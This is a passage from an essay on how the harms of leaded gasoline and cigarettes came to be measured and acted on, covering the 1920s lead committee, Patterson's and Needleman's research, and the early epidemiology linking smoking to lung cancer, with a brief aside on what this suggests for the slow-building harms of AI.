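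Hamilton stressed that lead builds up slowly and rarely produces striking symptoms. She said a company might control conditions inside a factory, but nobody could control them across the whole country. She asked the chemists to find a substitute. As an example, she described how British aircraft workers fell ill from a solvent in the varnish on fighter planes during the First World War, when Britain badly needed the planes. Someone asked a question in Parliament after each death, and after twelve deaths the government announced that its chemists had found a replacement.

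The shock led to effective action in that case because it revealed the same danger that the government needed to remove. The men who died had breathed the solvent, and replacing it with a new one solved the problem.

Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation spoke near the end. He called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of gasoline go 50 percent further, and perhaps eventually twice as far. He said that with the country worried about running out of oil, abandoning the additive merely because of fears would be an unheard-of blunder, and that if the companies had to stop, it should be because of proven facts. Burnham replied that the additive had not been a gift of God to the 11 men it had killed or the 149 it had poisoned.

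Howard put the burden of proof on the critics, but others at the conference had asked for proof of safety first. Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that treating all the country's gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and thought someone should first prove this harmless. The delegates chose a compromise. Two health officials proposed that an expert committee report by January and that sales stop until then. The Ethyl Corporation had already suspended sales, but Howard objected "most strenuously" to the conference telling the company to do so. The final resolution only endorsed the company's decision as wise. At Burnham's request, it also specified that the government should pay for the investigation.

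### The committee's 252 men

In the seven months it had, the committee arranged for examinations of 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Used leaded gasoline or worked with lead | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 77 | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | 21 |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 | – |

They found some damaged red blood cells, an early sign of lead absorption, but no obvious cases of lead poisoning among the men who used the fuel. So in January 1926 the committee concluded there was no good reason to ban the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use.

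This was a reasonable answer to the question the deaths had raised: whether leaded gasoline was poisoning the people who handled it, as tetraethyl lead had poisoned the men who made it. But the study provided little evidence about the chronic risk to the public. The drivers had used leaded gasoline for about two years, when few other cars burned it. All the subjects were adult men, so the study did not include children, who later proved most vulnerable. The tests could detect the signs of lead poisoning that doctors already knew, but they did not measure intelligence.

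The committee's estimate of what ordinary people would breathe was worse. It relied on a test at the Ethyl Corporation's laboratory, which concluded that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine and half the rest went into the oil, which would leave only about 15 percent for the air. Kovarik points out that nobody checked this against independent measurements in the street. When researchers made such measurements in the 1960s, they found far more lead.

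The committee complained about the short time it had and warned that widespread use of leaded gasoline might create conditions very different from those it had examined. It also warned that even the small amounts of lead stored in these men's bodies might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the surgeon general to ask Congress for money to continue it.

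No such public study followed. Kehoe later explained that because the committee had found no immediate danger, it seemed better to continue the research at the industry's expense, with the Public Health Service supervising. He ran that research himself for decades. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a history for the European Environment Agency, that the health service also recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon. The Ethyl Corporation readily agreed, which removed any pressure for the binding rules the committee had wanted. By 1936 the Federal Trade Commission was ordering competitors to stop criticising leaded gasoline, on the grounds that it was entirely safe for motorists and the public.

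Rosner and Markowitz argue that haste was not the only problem. In their view, the scientists could not separate their work from the needs of an economy built around the car, so they agreed to a short study that could not resolve a long-term question. Hayhurst's private letters support this view. He agreed that lead had no place in the human body but feared that progress could not continue under restrictions meant to keep it out. The committee's warnings suggest a more charitable explanation for its members' conduct, since they said plainly what they did not know but had no power to require further research.

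The shock helped reduce the danger that had caused it. New Jersey officials closed the Bayway unit, and the Ethyl Corporation, on its medical advisers' recommendation, stopped sending concentrated fluid to filling stations, where attendants had been splashing it on their hands. But the public was much less safe than it now believed. Hardly anyone had examined leaded gasoline, a new product, before October 1924, whereas after January 1926 its makers could point out that a distinguished federal committee had investigated it and found no reason to ban it.

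### The cancer scare and the Frank Statement

Smoking had no equivalent of Bayway, because lung cancer patients died one at a time in hospitals all over the country. The closest thing to a shocking event was a burst of news about research. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, one of the most widely read magazines in the United States, published "Cancer by the Carton", which told its readers about findings that had mostly concerned doctors until then.

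A year later Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger published an experiment with mice. They used a machine to smoke cigarettes, collected the tar, dissolved it in acetone and painted the mixture on the animals' shaved backs three times a week. Of the 81 mice painted with tar, 44 percent developed skin cancer. None of the mice painted with acetone alone did. The experiment could not show by itself that cigarettes caused cancer in people, because it tested tar on mouse skin and smokers inhale smoke into their lungs. But a photograph of a tumour was easier to understand than the earlier statistical comparisons of patients.

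The news frightened smokers and investors. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 9 percent between 1952 and 1954, and tobacco shares dropped. In December 1953 the heads of the leading cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its founder, John Hill, thought people would not believe flat denials, and recommended that the companies sponsor research.

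On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also said that they believed their products were not injurious, that the mouse experiments were inconclusive and that scientists disagreed about what caused lung cancer. They announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would pay for studies of smoking and health under a scientist of high standing. To direct the research, they chose Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the country's main cancer charity and who thought that heredity explained much of the disease. Most of the committee's grants went to general research on cancer and other diseases, which was often respectable but rarely tested whether cigarettes caused these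 diseases.

The tobacco companies deliberately did what the lead industry had done after 1925. In both cases, the public wanted to know whether a product was dangerous, and its makers offered to find out. The offer calmed the public and gave the industry a large say in what scientists studied.

Congress passed no law on smoking in response to the scare. Smokers switched to filter cigarettes, which companies advertised as milder or cleaner. Filters grew from about 1 percent of the market in 1952 to half by 1960. By 1958, cigarette consumption per adult was higher than before the scare. The shock had faded in about five years, even though the evidence against cigarettes had become stronger.

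Officials planned the news event that did lead to a national law, the 1965 requirement for warning labels on cigarettes. On Saturday 11 January 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry's committee presented its report on smoking to about 200 reporters. There had been no newly alarming deaths just before it, but this time a public body had gathered the evidence before the headlines and could use the attention to explain it. *Mother Jones* describes how Helmut Wakeham, research director at Philip Morris, urged his superiors the next month to drop their reticence about medical research. Wakeham later said the legal department's view was that "you couldn't be criticized for not knowing something".

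### Seven executives under oath

One of the most famous events in American tobacco policy was a congressional hearing thirty years later. In February 1994 David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), suggested that his agency might regulate cigarettes as a drug if their makers intended people to buy them for the nicotine. On 14 April the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified before a House subcommittee on health chaired by Henry Waxman. The surgeon general had concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive, but when Representative Ron Wyden asked each executive in turn whether it was, all seven said they believed it was not.

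The executives revealed no new fact about smoking, but television stations replayed the scene for years. It looked much worse within weeks, because newspapers began reporting on leaked company documents in which a tobacco lawyer had called nicotine addictive in 1963.

The hearing deserves only limited credit for the action that followed. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but never charged them, and they had testified only about what they believed. Republicans won the House in November 1994, so Waxman lost his chair. Thomas Bliley, from Richmond, Virginia, where Philip Morris had its main factory, took over the full committee and ended its tobacco investigation. The FDA issued its tobacco rule in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2000, and Congress did not give the agency power over cigarettes until 2009. Mississippi sued the industry a month after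 the hearing, but its lawyers had started work on the case well before.

The hearing put a simple claim by tobacco executives on the public record just before other people obtained documents that contradicted it. Without those documents, the hearing would have been another occasion on which tobacco executives disagreed with the surgeon general. The documents would still have been damning without the hearing, but they would not have been linked to seven famous executives.

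The timing was partly luck, as pessimists can fairly point out, but the contrast with 1924 better supports the conditional reading. After a shock, the public listens for a short time, and the outcome depends heavily on who has evidence to present. In 1924 the Ethyl Corporation had a government study that it had the right to approve, while by 1994 the tobacco industry's critics had the industry's own papers.

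The United States also began removing lead from gasoline in 1973 without a disaster to prompt it. The Bayway deaths played little part. According to Kovarik, when lawsuits over the new rules began in 1974, none of the lawyers knew about the dispute of the 1920s. In 1984 the *New York Times* described Chicago's ban on leaded gasoline as the first of its kind, although it had reported the bans of the 1920s.

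This makes it doubtful that a dramatic accident would lead to action on AI's slow-building harms. If a chatbot gave one user lethal advice, the company might fix the fault, and people might feel safer without learning anything about the effects of years of ordinary use.

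## How was the harm from leaded gasoline made measurable?

For almost 40 years after the federal committee reported in 1926, most of what anyone knew about lead in the human body came from a single laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The Ethyl Corporation, General Motors and DuPont gave an initial $130,000 to fund it and put it under Robert Kehoe, the physician from the guinea pig experiment, who also became Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe spent decades measuring lead in people and found nothing alarming.

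Kehoe's conclusions can surely be explained in part by his employers' money, but he also chose comparison groups that would have misled a researcher with no stake in the answer.

### Comparing lead with more lead

After workers died at the General Motors plant in Dayton, Kehoe compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men in the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. In 1925, Yandell Henderson and David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the second group might well have breathed the fumes too. Needleman and Gee recount that Kehoe eventually accepted their objection and looked for people who lived away from industry. In a farming village outside Mexico City, he tested the food, the dishes and the villagers. The villagers had lead in them too, and for the rest of his career Kehoe cited them as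 evidence that the lead in Americans was natural.

The villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports that Kehoe had measured the lead in the dishes but dismissed it. The chemicals, instruments and air in laboratories like Kehoe's also contained lead, which raised every reading.

A bad comparison group can hide much of the harm from lead. Suppose that each microgram of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) lowers a child's IQ by half a point. This is close to the result of a later study by Bellinger and colleagues, who followed children from infancy and found that an extra 10 µg/dL at age two went with 5.8 fewer IQ points at age ten. Now suppose that a researcher in a polluted city compares children at 25 µg/dL with supposedly unexposed children at 20.

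| Comparison | Loss it shows | Children needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25 µg/dL with 20 | 2.5 points | about 565 |
| 25 µg/dL with almost none | about 12.5 points | about 23 |

The last column is the number of children the researcher would have to test for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. It assumes the usual spread of IQ scores (a standard deviation of 15) and the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The bad comparison shows only a fifth of the loss, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many children. The real distortion was probably worse, because the first few micrograms do more damage than later ones.

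Researchers made this mistake well after Kehoe's early work. Bellinger and Bellinger (2006) describe a 1972 study that compared children whose blood lead averaged 58 µg/dL with controls who averaged 38, some of them as high as 55. Because the two groups had similar developmental problems, the study attributed the problems to poor parenting and deprivation instead of lead. Doctors today would consider treating many of those controls to remove lead from their bodies.

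*Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975) compared two groups of children who all lived within about seven kilometres of a large smelter. Blood lead averaged 48 µg/dL in the higher-lead group and 27 in the comparison group. The higher-lead group scored 95 on the non-verbal part of the IQ test, against 103 for the comparison group, but the groups did not differ in verbal or overall IQ. These results could mean that lead did little, or that it had harmed both groups.

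### The man who wanted to date the Earth

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem while working out the age of the Earth. Uranium decays very slowly into particular isotopes of lead (lead atoms with different masses), so the proportions of these isotopes can be used to measure age. Patterson used them to show that the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, when most geologists thought it was about 3 billion.

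Isotopes also let a chemist measure very small amounts of lead. The chemist adds a known quantity of one isotope to a sample and measures how far the isotope proportions shift. The less lead the sample already contains, the bigger the shift. But the measurement also includes any lead from laboratory dust, and Patterson's samples held so little lead that a speck could ruin them. So he filtered the air in his laboratory, purified the water and chemicals, and had his staff work in gowns and masks.

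Patterson noticed far more stray lead in his chemicals, and in soil and ice, than theory predicted. He wanted to know where it came from, though many chemists would have treated it as a nuisance and moved on once they had dealt with it. He needed samples from places or times that modern lead had hardly touched. He took ice cores in Greenland, which he could slice and date to show how much lead had been in the air in each period. He had tuna brought up from deep in the Pacific, with great care to avoid contamination. His human samples were mummies buried in sandy soil before the Iron Age.

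Patterson concluded that modern people carried vastly more lead than their distant ancestors. How much more is uncertain. Needleman gives a factor of 100 in his 1998 article and 600 in his history with Gee, and in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992) he cites Patterson for a factor of 1,000. A 2023 review, *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese*, gives a range of 50 to 500 for people today. Even the lowest of these figures contradicts the idea that Kehoe's villagers had natural levels of lead.

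Patterson set out the argument in 1965 in a long article for the *Archives of Environmental Health*, whose editor had asked him for an editorial. Kehoe, one of the reviewers, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publishing the paper so that everyone could see its faults.

Patterson mainly objected to calling the average amount of lead in blood "normal", because people then assumed it must be harmless. He proposed calling it "typical", and keeping "natural" for the amount people had before they began to mine and smelt lead. Kehoe's comparison groups had typical amounts of lead, so they could not show what an uncontaminated body was like.

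Kehoe replied in his letter to the editor that people seemed to have adapted to the extra lead. Patterson thought a few thousand years was far too short for humans to evolve a defence. Kehoe was right, though, that a level far above the natural one is not automatically harmful. Patterson suspected that the extra lead was disturbing everyone's body chemistry unnoticed, but he had not shown that it harmed any ordinary child.

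Patterson later told Needleman that a group from the Ethyl Corporation visited him and tried to "buy me out through research support". He responded with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day get the company's operations shut down. Afterwards, the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, the American Petroleum Institute ended another, and some of his university's trustees tried to get him fired. This is Patterson's own account, from a 1992 letter, and it does not establish who caused him to lose the contracts.

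### Kehoe and Patterson in the Senate

Both men testified in June 1966 before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee on pollution. Surgeon General William Stewart had already told the senators that low doses of lead might do subtle but serious harm, especially to children and pregnant women. This may have been the first time the government put that worry on record.

Kehoe told Muskie there was not "the slightest evidence" that motorists or traffic policemen were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. He said the amount in Cincinnati's air had fallen, despite the extra cars, because the city was burning better coal. Needleman points out that Kehoe's team had taken more of its early samples at industrial sites, which may alone explain the fall. When Muskie asked whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of outright poisoning, Kehoe said he had "more experience in this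 field than anyone else alive".

Patterson testified a week later. He said that natural processes moved about 10,000 tons of lead around the planet each year, while industry put out millions. He cited data from a national air-monitoring network that showed lead rising in Cincinnati's air. He also said that city dwellers had about 50 percent more lead in their blood than people outside the cities, and he blamed the air because their food did not explain the difference. He attacked the Public Health Service for working with the lead industry on a survey of three cities that did not distinguish typical lead levels from natural ones. When Muskie asked whether that distinction was a logical one to draw, Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

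Kehoe and Patterson also disagreed about what lead poisoning was. Kehoe thought a person either had it or did not. Patterson said the body responded by degrees: "There is no abrupt change between a response and no response." If Patterson was right, doctors who looked only for recognisable cases would miss most of the damage.

The industry kept its influence after the hearings. In 1970 the EPA commissioned a report on airborne lead from the National Research Council. The council's staff left Patterson off the committee but let industry scientists draft parts of the text. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that lead in the air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre raised people's blood lead. Patterson sat on the next such committee and got a chapter of dissent into its 1980 report.

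Pessimists have a good case here, because chance helped expose Kehoe's mistake. The man who exposed it was not looking for a public health problem, and he had the right laboratory only because he wanted to date rocks. Later work depended less on chance. In 1970, the federal government began spending substantial sums to study how lead affects children, for the first time since 1925.

### Two thousand children's teeth

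Through a community health centre in North Philadelphia, Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician with training in psychiatry, met a teenager who had trouble with words and ideas. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, this made him wonder how many of the centre's young patients had undiagnosed lead poisoning. In 1943 the neurologist Randolph Byers and his colleague Elizabeth Lord had already reported lasting damage in children who seemed to have recovered from lead poisoning. Needleman writes that the industry's trade association threatened Byers with a million-dollar lawsuit.

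Needleman measured children's past exposure to lead using baby teeth, which store lead as bone does and fall out anyway. A blood test would show little about how much lead a seven-year-old had absorbed at two, and no parent would agree to have a healthy child's bone cut open for a study. In a first test, Needleman analysed 109 teeth from dental clinics in and around Philadelphia. Teeth from the inner city averaged 51 parts per million of lead, compared with 11 for those from the suburbs.

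Between 1975 and 1978 he and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns next to Boston. They selected the children whose lead levels were in roughly the highest and lowest tenths. They excluded some of these, including any with a head injury or a history of lead poisoning, and gave the rest a long series of tests. They also examined the parents' IQ, the children's medical histories and many other things that might affect a child's scores.

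*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) compares 58 children who had high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The high-lead children scored lower on the IQ test, by about five points according to Needleman and Gee, and did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. None of 39 other variables explained the differences.

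Teachers answered 11 questions about each child who gave a tooth, such as whether the child was easily distracted or could follow a series of instructions. Across all 2,146 children, teachers reported problems more often as the lead in the teeth increased. A few unusual children could more easily explain a gap between two small groups than this steady rise. The low-lead children had grown up in the 1970s and certainly had some lead in them too, so the study probably understated the damage.

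Some people dismissed a five-point difference as trivial, since it is not much larger than the error in an IQ test. But a test's error raises one child's score and lowers another's, so it mostly cancels out over a large group, while a drop in the average does not. Bellinger and Bellinger point out that the drop that roughly doubles the number of people who score below 70 also cuts the number above 130 by about half:

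| | Average IQ of 100 | Average IQ of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 70 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Score above 130 | 2.3% | 1.0% |

In a population of a million, that is about 25,000 more people who may need special help and about 13,000 fewer with exceptionally high scores.

### The case against Needleman

Critics made three main complaints. They said Needleman had not properly controlled for confounders, which are other factors that could link lead to low scores without lead causing them. Poverty is the obvious one, because poor children often live where there is more lead and also do worse at school for other reasons. Critics also said he had chosen which children to include in a biased way, and had run so many tests that some were bound to show a difference by luck. If a researcher runs 12 independent tests on two groups that do not really differ, the chance of at least one "significant" result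 at the 5 percent level is 46 percent.

These are reasonable questions about any study of this kind. Needleman probably added to the doubts by refusing to give his data to the lead industry, which he feared would distort them, although he did share them with other scientists. By his account, reanalyses by his own team and by an EPA office confirmed the link between lead and IQ, and he thought they had settled the matter by 1986.

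It came back in 1990, when the Justice Department asked him to help in a lawsuit over lead pollution in Midvale, Utah. Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, psychologists who were witnesses for the defence, spent two days going through his printouts. The case ended in a $63 million settlement, but the two had written a long document accusing him of unscientific conduct. A lawyer whose firm had represented the Ethyl Corporation and DuPont sent it to the federal office that investigated scientific misconduct.

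The University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, opened an inquiry in 1991. Its first panel found no fraud but said it could not rule out misrepresentation. Needleman demanded a public hearing and got one after nearly 400 scientists signed a petition and he went to federal court.

At the hearing he cross-examined his accusers himself. They had suggested that he dropped children after seeing their IQ scores. He produced a line of computer code that excluded children with a head injury, a history of lead poisoning or a first language other than English. The line appeared 24 times in the printouts they had examined. The code shows that he applied the same rules to every child, but not when he chose them. Scarr agreed with the chairman that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct.

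In May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of scientific misconduct. According to Pitt Med, the medical school's magazine, the investigating committee judged Needleman's conclusions robust, but told him to correct some of his published descriptions of his methods and to open his data to any interested scholar. Federal investigators finished in 1994, and Education Week's *Health Column* (1994) reported that they had found errors and misrepresentations in several of his articles, but not misconduct. His obituary in Valley News (2017) noted that the errors did not affect his main conclusion. Needleman told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending.

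Other researchers decided whether lead lowers IQ, which no hearing could do, by repeating the work with different children in different countries. By Needleman's count, they had done this more than a dozen times by 1992. Animal experiments also mattered, because a scientist can give lead to one group and not another, so poverty cannot explain the result. Bellinger and Bellinger consider the close match between the animal and human findings critical to the case that lead was the cause.

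### A whole country as the experiment

Needleman had shown what lead in children's bodies might be doing to them, but not how much of that lead came from gasoline. Old paint, food cans and water pipes also contained lead.

The national health survey of 1976 to 1980 made the harm measurable. *Kathryn R. Mahaffey* (2009), an obituary of a government scientist, credits her with making sure the survey counted lead-poisoned children accurately. The survey covered 27,801 people, and a federal laboratory tested the blood of 9,933 of them for lead. *National Estimates of Blood Lead Levels* (Mahaffey, Annest and colleagues, 1982) reported that only 22 percent of people aged six months to 74 years had blood lead levels below 10 µg/dL.

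Even more surprisingly, the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent over the four years, from a little under 15 µg/dL to a little over 9, while the amount of lead that refiners used in gasoline fell by about half.

This was a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control changes people's exposure. Needleman had to compare children from different families and adjust for the differences, but with the survey, researchers could compare the country with itself a few years earlier. Blood lead fell among rich and poor, black and white, and city and country people at the same time. Poverty and bad parenting can't explain that fall, though they might explain why one child has more lead than another.

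The statisticians also checked other explanations for the fall. Laboratory staff had been testing control samples without knowing which samples were controls, and the results showed no drift over the four years, according to LEAD Action News, an Australian campaign group's newsletter. Changes in paint or diet seemed unlikely to explain such a fast and widespread fall.

Other evidence made it less likely that blood lead and gasoline lead had fallen together by coincidence. *Relation of pediatric blood lead levels to lead in gasoline* (Billick, Curran and Shier, 1980) had found that the blood lead of New York City's children tracked the lead in gasoline sold there from 1970 to 1976. In Italy, researchers used isotopes, as Patterson had. Refiners supplied the area around Turin with gasoline containing lead from Broken Hill, an Australian mine whose lead has an unusual mix of isotopes. After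 they stopped in 1979, the Broken Hill signature in local people's blood fell by 30 percent, which suggested that gasoline had supplied about that share of their lead. The American figures imply a larger share, unless other sources were shrinking too.

The survey came after the first federal limits of 1973, and it could detect the effect of gasoline only because the amount of lead in gasoline was already falling. The officials who wrote those limits had no comparable evidence, and waiting for it would not have worked because only action to reduce lead could produce it. The results were available in time for the much deeper cut of 1985.

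### Whose blood is normal?

As the air got cleaner, researchers also gained the comparison groups that Kehoe had lacked. When nearly 90 percent of young American children had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood, hardly anyone could study whether 10 was harmful. As lead levels fell and more children dropped below 10, researchers compared them with children who had slightly more and found a difference. Officials then lowered the level of concern, and other researchers tested the new level.

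The official threshold for too much lead in a child's blood fell from 60 µg/dL in the 1960s to 10 in 1991. A child with 35 µg/dL would have been considered healthy in 1971 but overexposed by the end of the decade. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halved the threshold to 5 in 2012, which nearly doubled the number of children it considered at risk from about a quarter of a million, according to Rosner and Markowitz (2012). It lowered the threshold again to 3.5 in 2021.

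Lead poisoning had been mainly a disease of poor children, and many doctors blamed their mothers for not watching them. Bellinger and Bellinger argue that each cut in the threshold brought in more children from families with money and influence, who were better placed to demand action. But Undark's *America's Misguided War on Childhood Lead Exposures* argues that the later cuts draw thousands of mildly exposed children, often from wealthier areas, into monitoring that does them little measurable good, and distract from the badly poisoned children who remain in the inner cities.

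Britain used a blood survey to much less effect. In 1982 the government set an "action level" of 25 µg/dL, below the 35 that an expert committee had recommended two years earlier. But officials had chosen the number from a survey showing that the vast majority of people were already below it, so it required almost no change. Erik Millstone, who wrote the British part of Needleman and Gee's history, says the country habitually set targets for lead only after it had already met them.

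Basing a limit on a survey is not always an evasion. Since 2012 the CDC has used survey data to set its own figure so that only about one young child in 40 exceeds it. The CDC uses this figure to find the most exposed children and does not present it as a safe level. The British government, by contrast, presented its committee's 1980 report as if it proved that children's blood lead was harmless.

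Britain began to encourage unleaded petrol with a lower tax in 1987. Official monitoring of children's blood lead ended at about the same time, so the evidence of how much British children benefited from the change is patchy.

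## How smoking was shown to cause lung cancer

Researchers studying smoking could compare smokers with the millions of people who had never smoked, whereas lead researchers had no such comparison group. But the link to lung cancer was still hard to establish, because the disease appeared decades after the first cigarette, most smokers never got it, and a few people who had never smoked did. Researchers also couldn't randomly assign half of a group to smoke for 30 years and compare how many people in each half developed lung cancer. They had to study people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke, and the smokers might differ from the non-smokers in many other ways.

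Researchers first had to establish that lung cancer was really becoming more common. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports that recorded deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. The statistician Percy Stocks replied that deaths from cancers of the airways had risen as fast in rural districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities.

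Early evidence against cigarettes had little influence. Two German studies of 1939 and 1943 found that most lung cancer patients smoked, but *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that scientists writing in English rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war. In 1947 Ernest Kennaway published a detailed study of death records that also pointed to cigarettes. According to *Medicine and the Public*, it had little influence because few people then accepted a statistical correlation as an explanation.

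### Working back from the patients

Ernst Wynder was a medical student when he saw the autopsy of a man with lung cancer, whose widow said he had smoked two packs a day. Thun recounts in *When truth is unwelcome* that Wynder began interviewing patients in 1948 with no training in statistics. He then persuaded Evarts Graham, a leading chest surgeon in St Louis and a heavy smoker, to let him question patients there. Graham doubted the study was needed but later introduced Wynder to surgeons around the country.

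Researchers used a case-control study, in which they ask people who have a disease and similar people who do not about their past. This design suits diseases that take decades to develop because the exposure has already happened. In 1950 Wynder and Graham published a study of 684 proven cases of lung cancer. Of the 605 men with the main types of the disease, only 1.3 percent were non-smokers, compared with 14.6 percent of other male hospital patients of similar ages. Just over half of the men with cancer had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19 percent of the others.

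Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, working in London, expected to find that road tar or car exhaust was to blame for lung cancer. Twenty hospitals notified them of cancer patients. For each patient with lung cancer, an interviewer also questioned someone of the same sex and about the same age who was in the same hospital with a different disease. This gave them 709 pairs, 649 of men and 60 of women. They counted anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

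Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other patients. The difference looks small at first because so many British men smoked. But there were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with cancer and 23 among the other patients, and the first ratio is 14 times the second. For a rare disease, this figure, called the odds ratio, is roughly how many times higher smokers' risk is than non-smokers'. Thun points out that neither team had a method for calculating it in 1950, and thinks the response would have been stronger if they had.

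One weakness of the study was that the interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer and could have pressed them harder about smoking. Because of hospital errors, however, they had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these people would have been recorded as heavy smokers too, but their answers resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer. Doll and Hill also considered whether people with bad lungs might overstate their smoking, but patients with other lung diseases had not done so.

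They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer. The habit always came before the symptoms, and they could not think of anything that would make people both take up smoking and develop cancer 20 to 50 years later. However, they were puzzled that the patients with lung cancer were slightly less likely than the others to say that they inhaled.

Three more case-control studies appeared within the same nine months, but most doctors smoked, and most did not accept the conclusion. Graham gave up cigarettes in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

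There were also reasonable grounds for doubt. Both large studies relied on sick people's memories and used hospital patients to represent everyone without lung cancer. In *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations* (Korteweg, 1956), a Dutch researcher described the choice of comparison group as a serious problem for all studies of this kind. He thought mathematical proof would never be possible. Before anyone acted against smoking, he wanted strong signs that it was an important cause and good reason to think nothing else was the main one.

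### Following people forward

To get around these problems, researchers used cohort studies, in which they asked healthy people about their smoking and then tracked who died. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, but many participants had already been smoking for decades when they joined, so the deaths began at once.

Doll and Hill surveyed British doctors about their smoking, and 40,701 replied. In the study's first four and a half years, 1,714 of the men aged 35 and over died, 84 of them from lung cancer. The disease killed about 7 in every 100,000 non-smokers each year. The rate per 100,000 was about 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for people who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day.

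In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months. *The Case Against the Cigarette* reports that lung cancer killed 12.8 of every 100,000 men who had never smoked cigarettes each year, and 127.2 of every 100,000 who had. The rate rose with the number of cigarettes smoked, and it was lower among men who had quit than among those who still smoked.

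If a man answered a questionnaire while healthy, a later diagnosis could not have influenced his answers or an interviewer's record of them. The researchers also no longer had to assume that hospital patients smoked as much as everyone else, because smokers and non-smokers came from the same list of people. Since all the subjects in the British study were doctors, differences in occupation or access to diagnosis were unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap.

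Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician at the Mayo Clinic, still suspected that the cohorts were unrepresentative. If the non-smokers who joined were unusually healthy, they would die less often than the smokers even if smoking were harmless. But this initial health advantage should fade with time. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes how defenders of the studies used this as a test. The link between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger in the later years of follow-up, the opposite of what Berkson's explanation predicts.

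In another large study, Hammond later matched smokers and non-smokers on height, education, religion, drinking, occupational exposures and whether they lived in a city. Over 22 months, 1.64 percent of the smokers died from any cause, compared with 0.88 percent of the non-smokers. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers measure, and the most famous critic of the studies proposed one that nobody had thought to measure.

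### Fisher's hidden gene

Ronald Fisher was a geneticist who had also invented many of the methods other statisticians used. In letters to *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which he reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he agreed that the early studies had justified further research but denied that they had settled anything. He feared that the claim that smoking caused lung cancer would turn out to be a "catastrophic and complacent howler" and discredit statistics.

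Fisher offered two other explanations. An early, unnoticed stage of cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke. Or some people might inherit genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In that case smokers would get lung cancer more often than nonsmokers, and heavy smokers more often than light ones, even if cigarettes did not cause it. Lower rates among people who had quit would not prove that smoking caused cancer either, because those who found it easy to quit might also have different genes.

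He had some evidence from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while non-identical twins share about half. Among male twins in Germany, 12 of 51 identical pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. Data from Eliot Slater, a London psychiatrist, suggested that this was not just because identical twins copied each other more. Of 27 pairs of female identical twins who had grown up apart, only 4 differed, about the same proportion as among pairs who had grown up together.

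The twin data gave Fisher good grounds for saying that genes influence smoking, but his argument also required the same genes to cause lung cancer, and he had no data on that. He admitted that genes could not explain why the disease had become so much more common, since a population's genes barely change in 50 years. He argued that smoking could not explain the rise either, because women had taken up cigarettes faster than men over those decades, yet lung cancer had risen faster in men. But most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had started only recently. In a 1955 survey, 67.5 percent of American women had never smoked, compared with 22.9 percent of men.

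Fisher wrote that anyone who believed the statistics on cigarettes should also believe that inhaling the smoke protected people from cancer. This was a fair point against the 1950 study, but four later studies of men found that smokers who inhaled had more lung cancer than those who didn't, as one would expect if smoke causes it.

In 1959, the government statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues including Hammond answered the genetic theory in a review. They could not rule out such a gene, so they worked out what properties it would need to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

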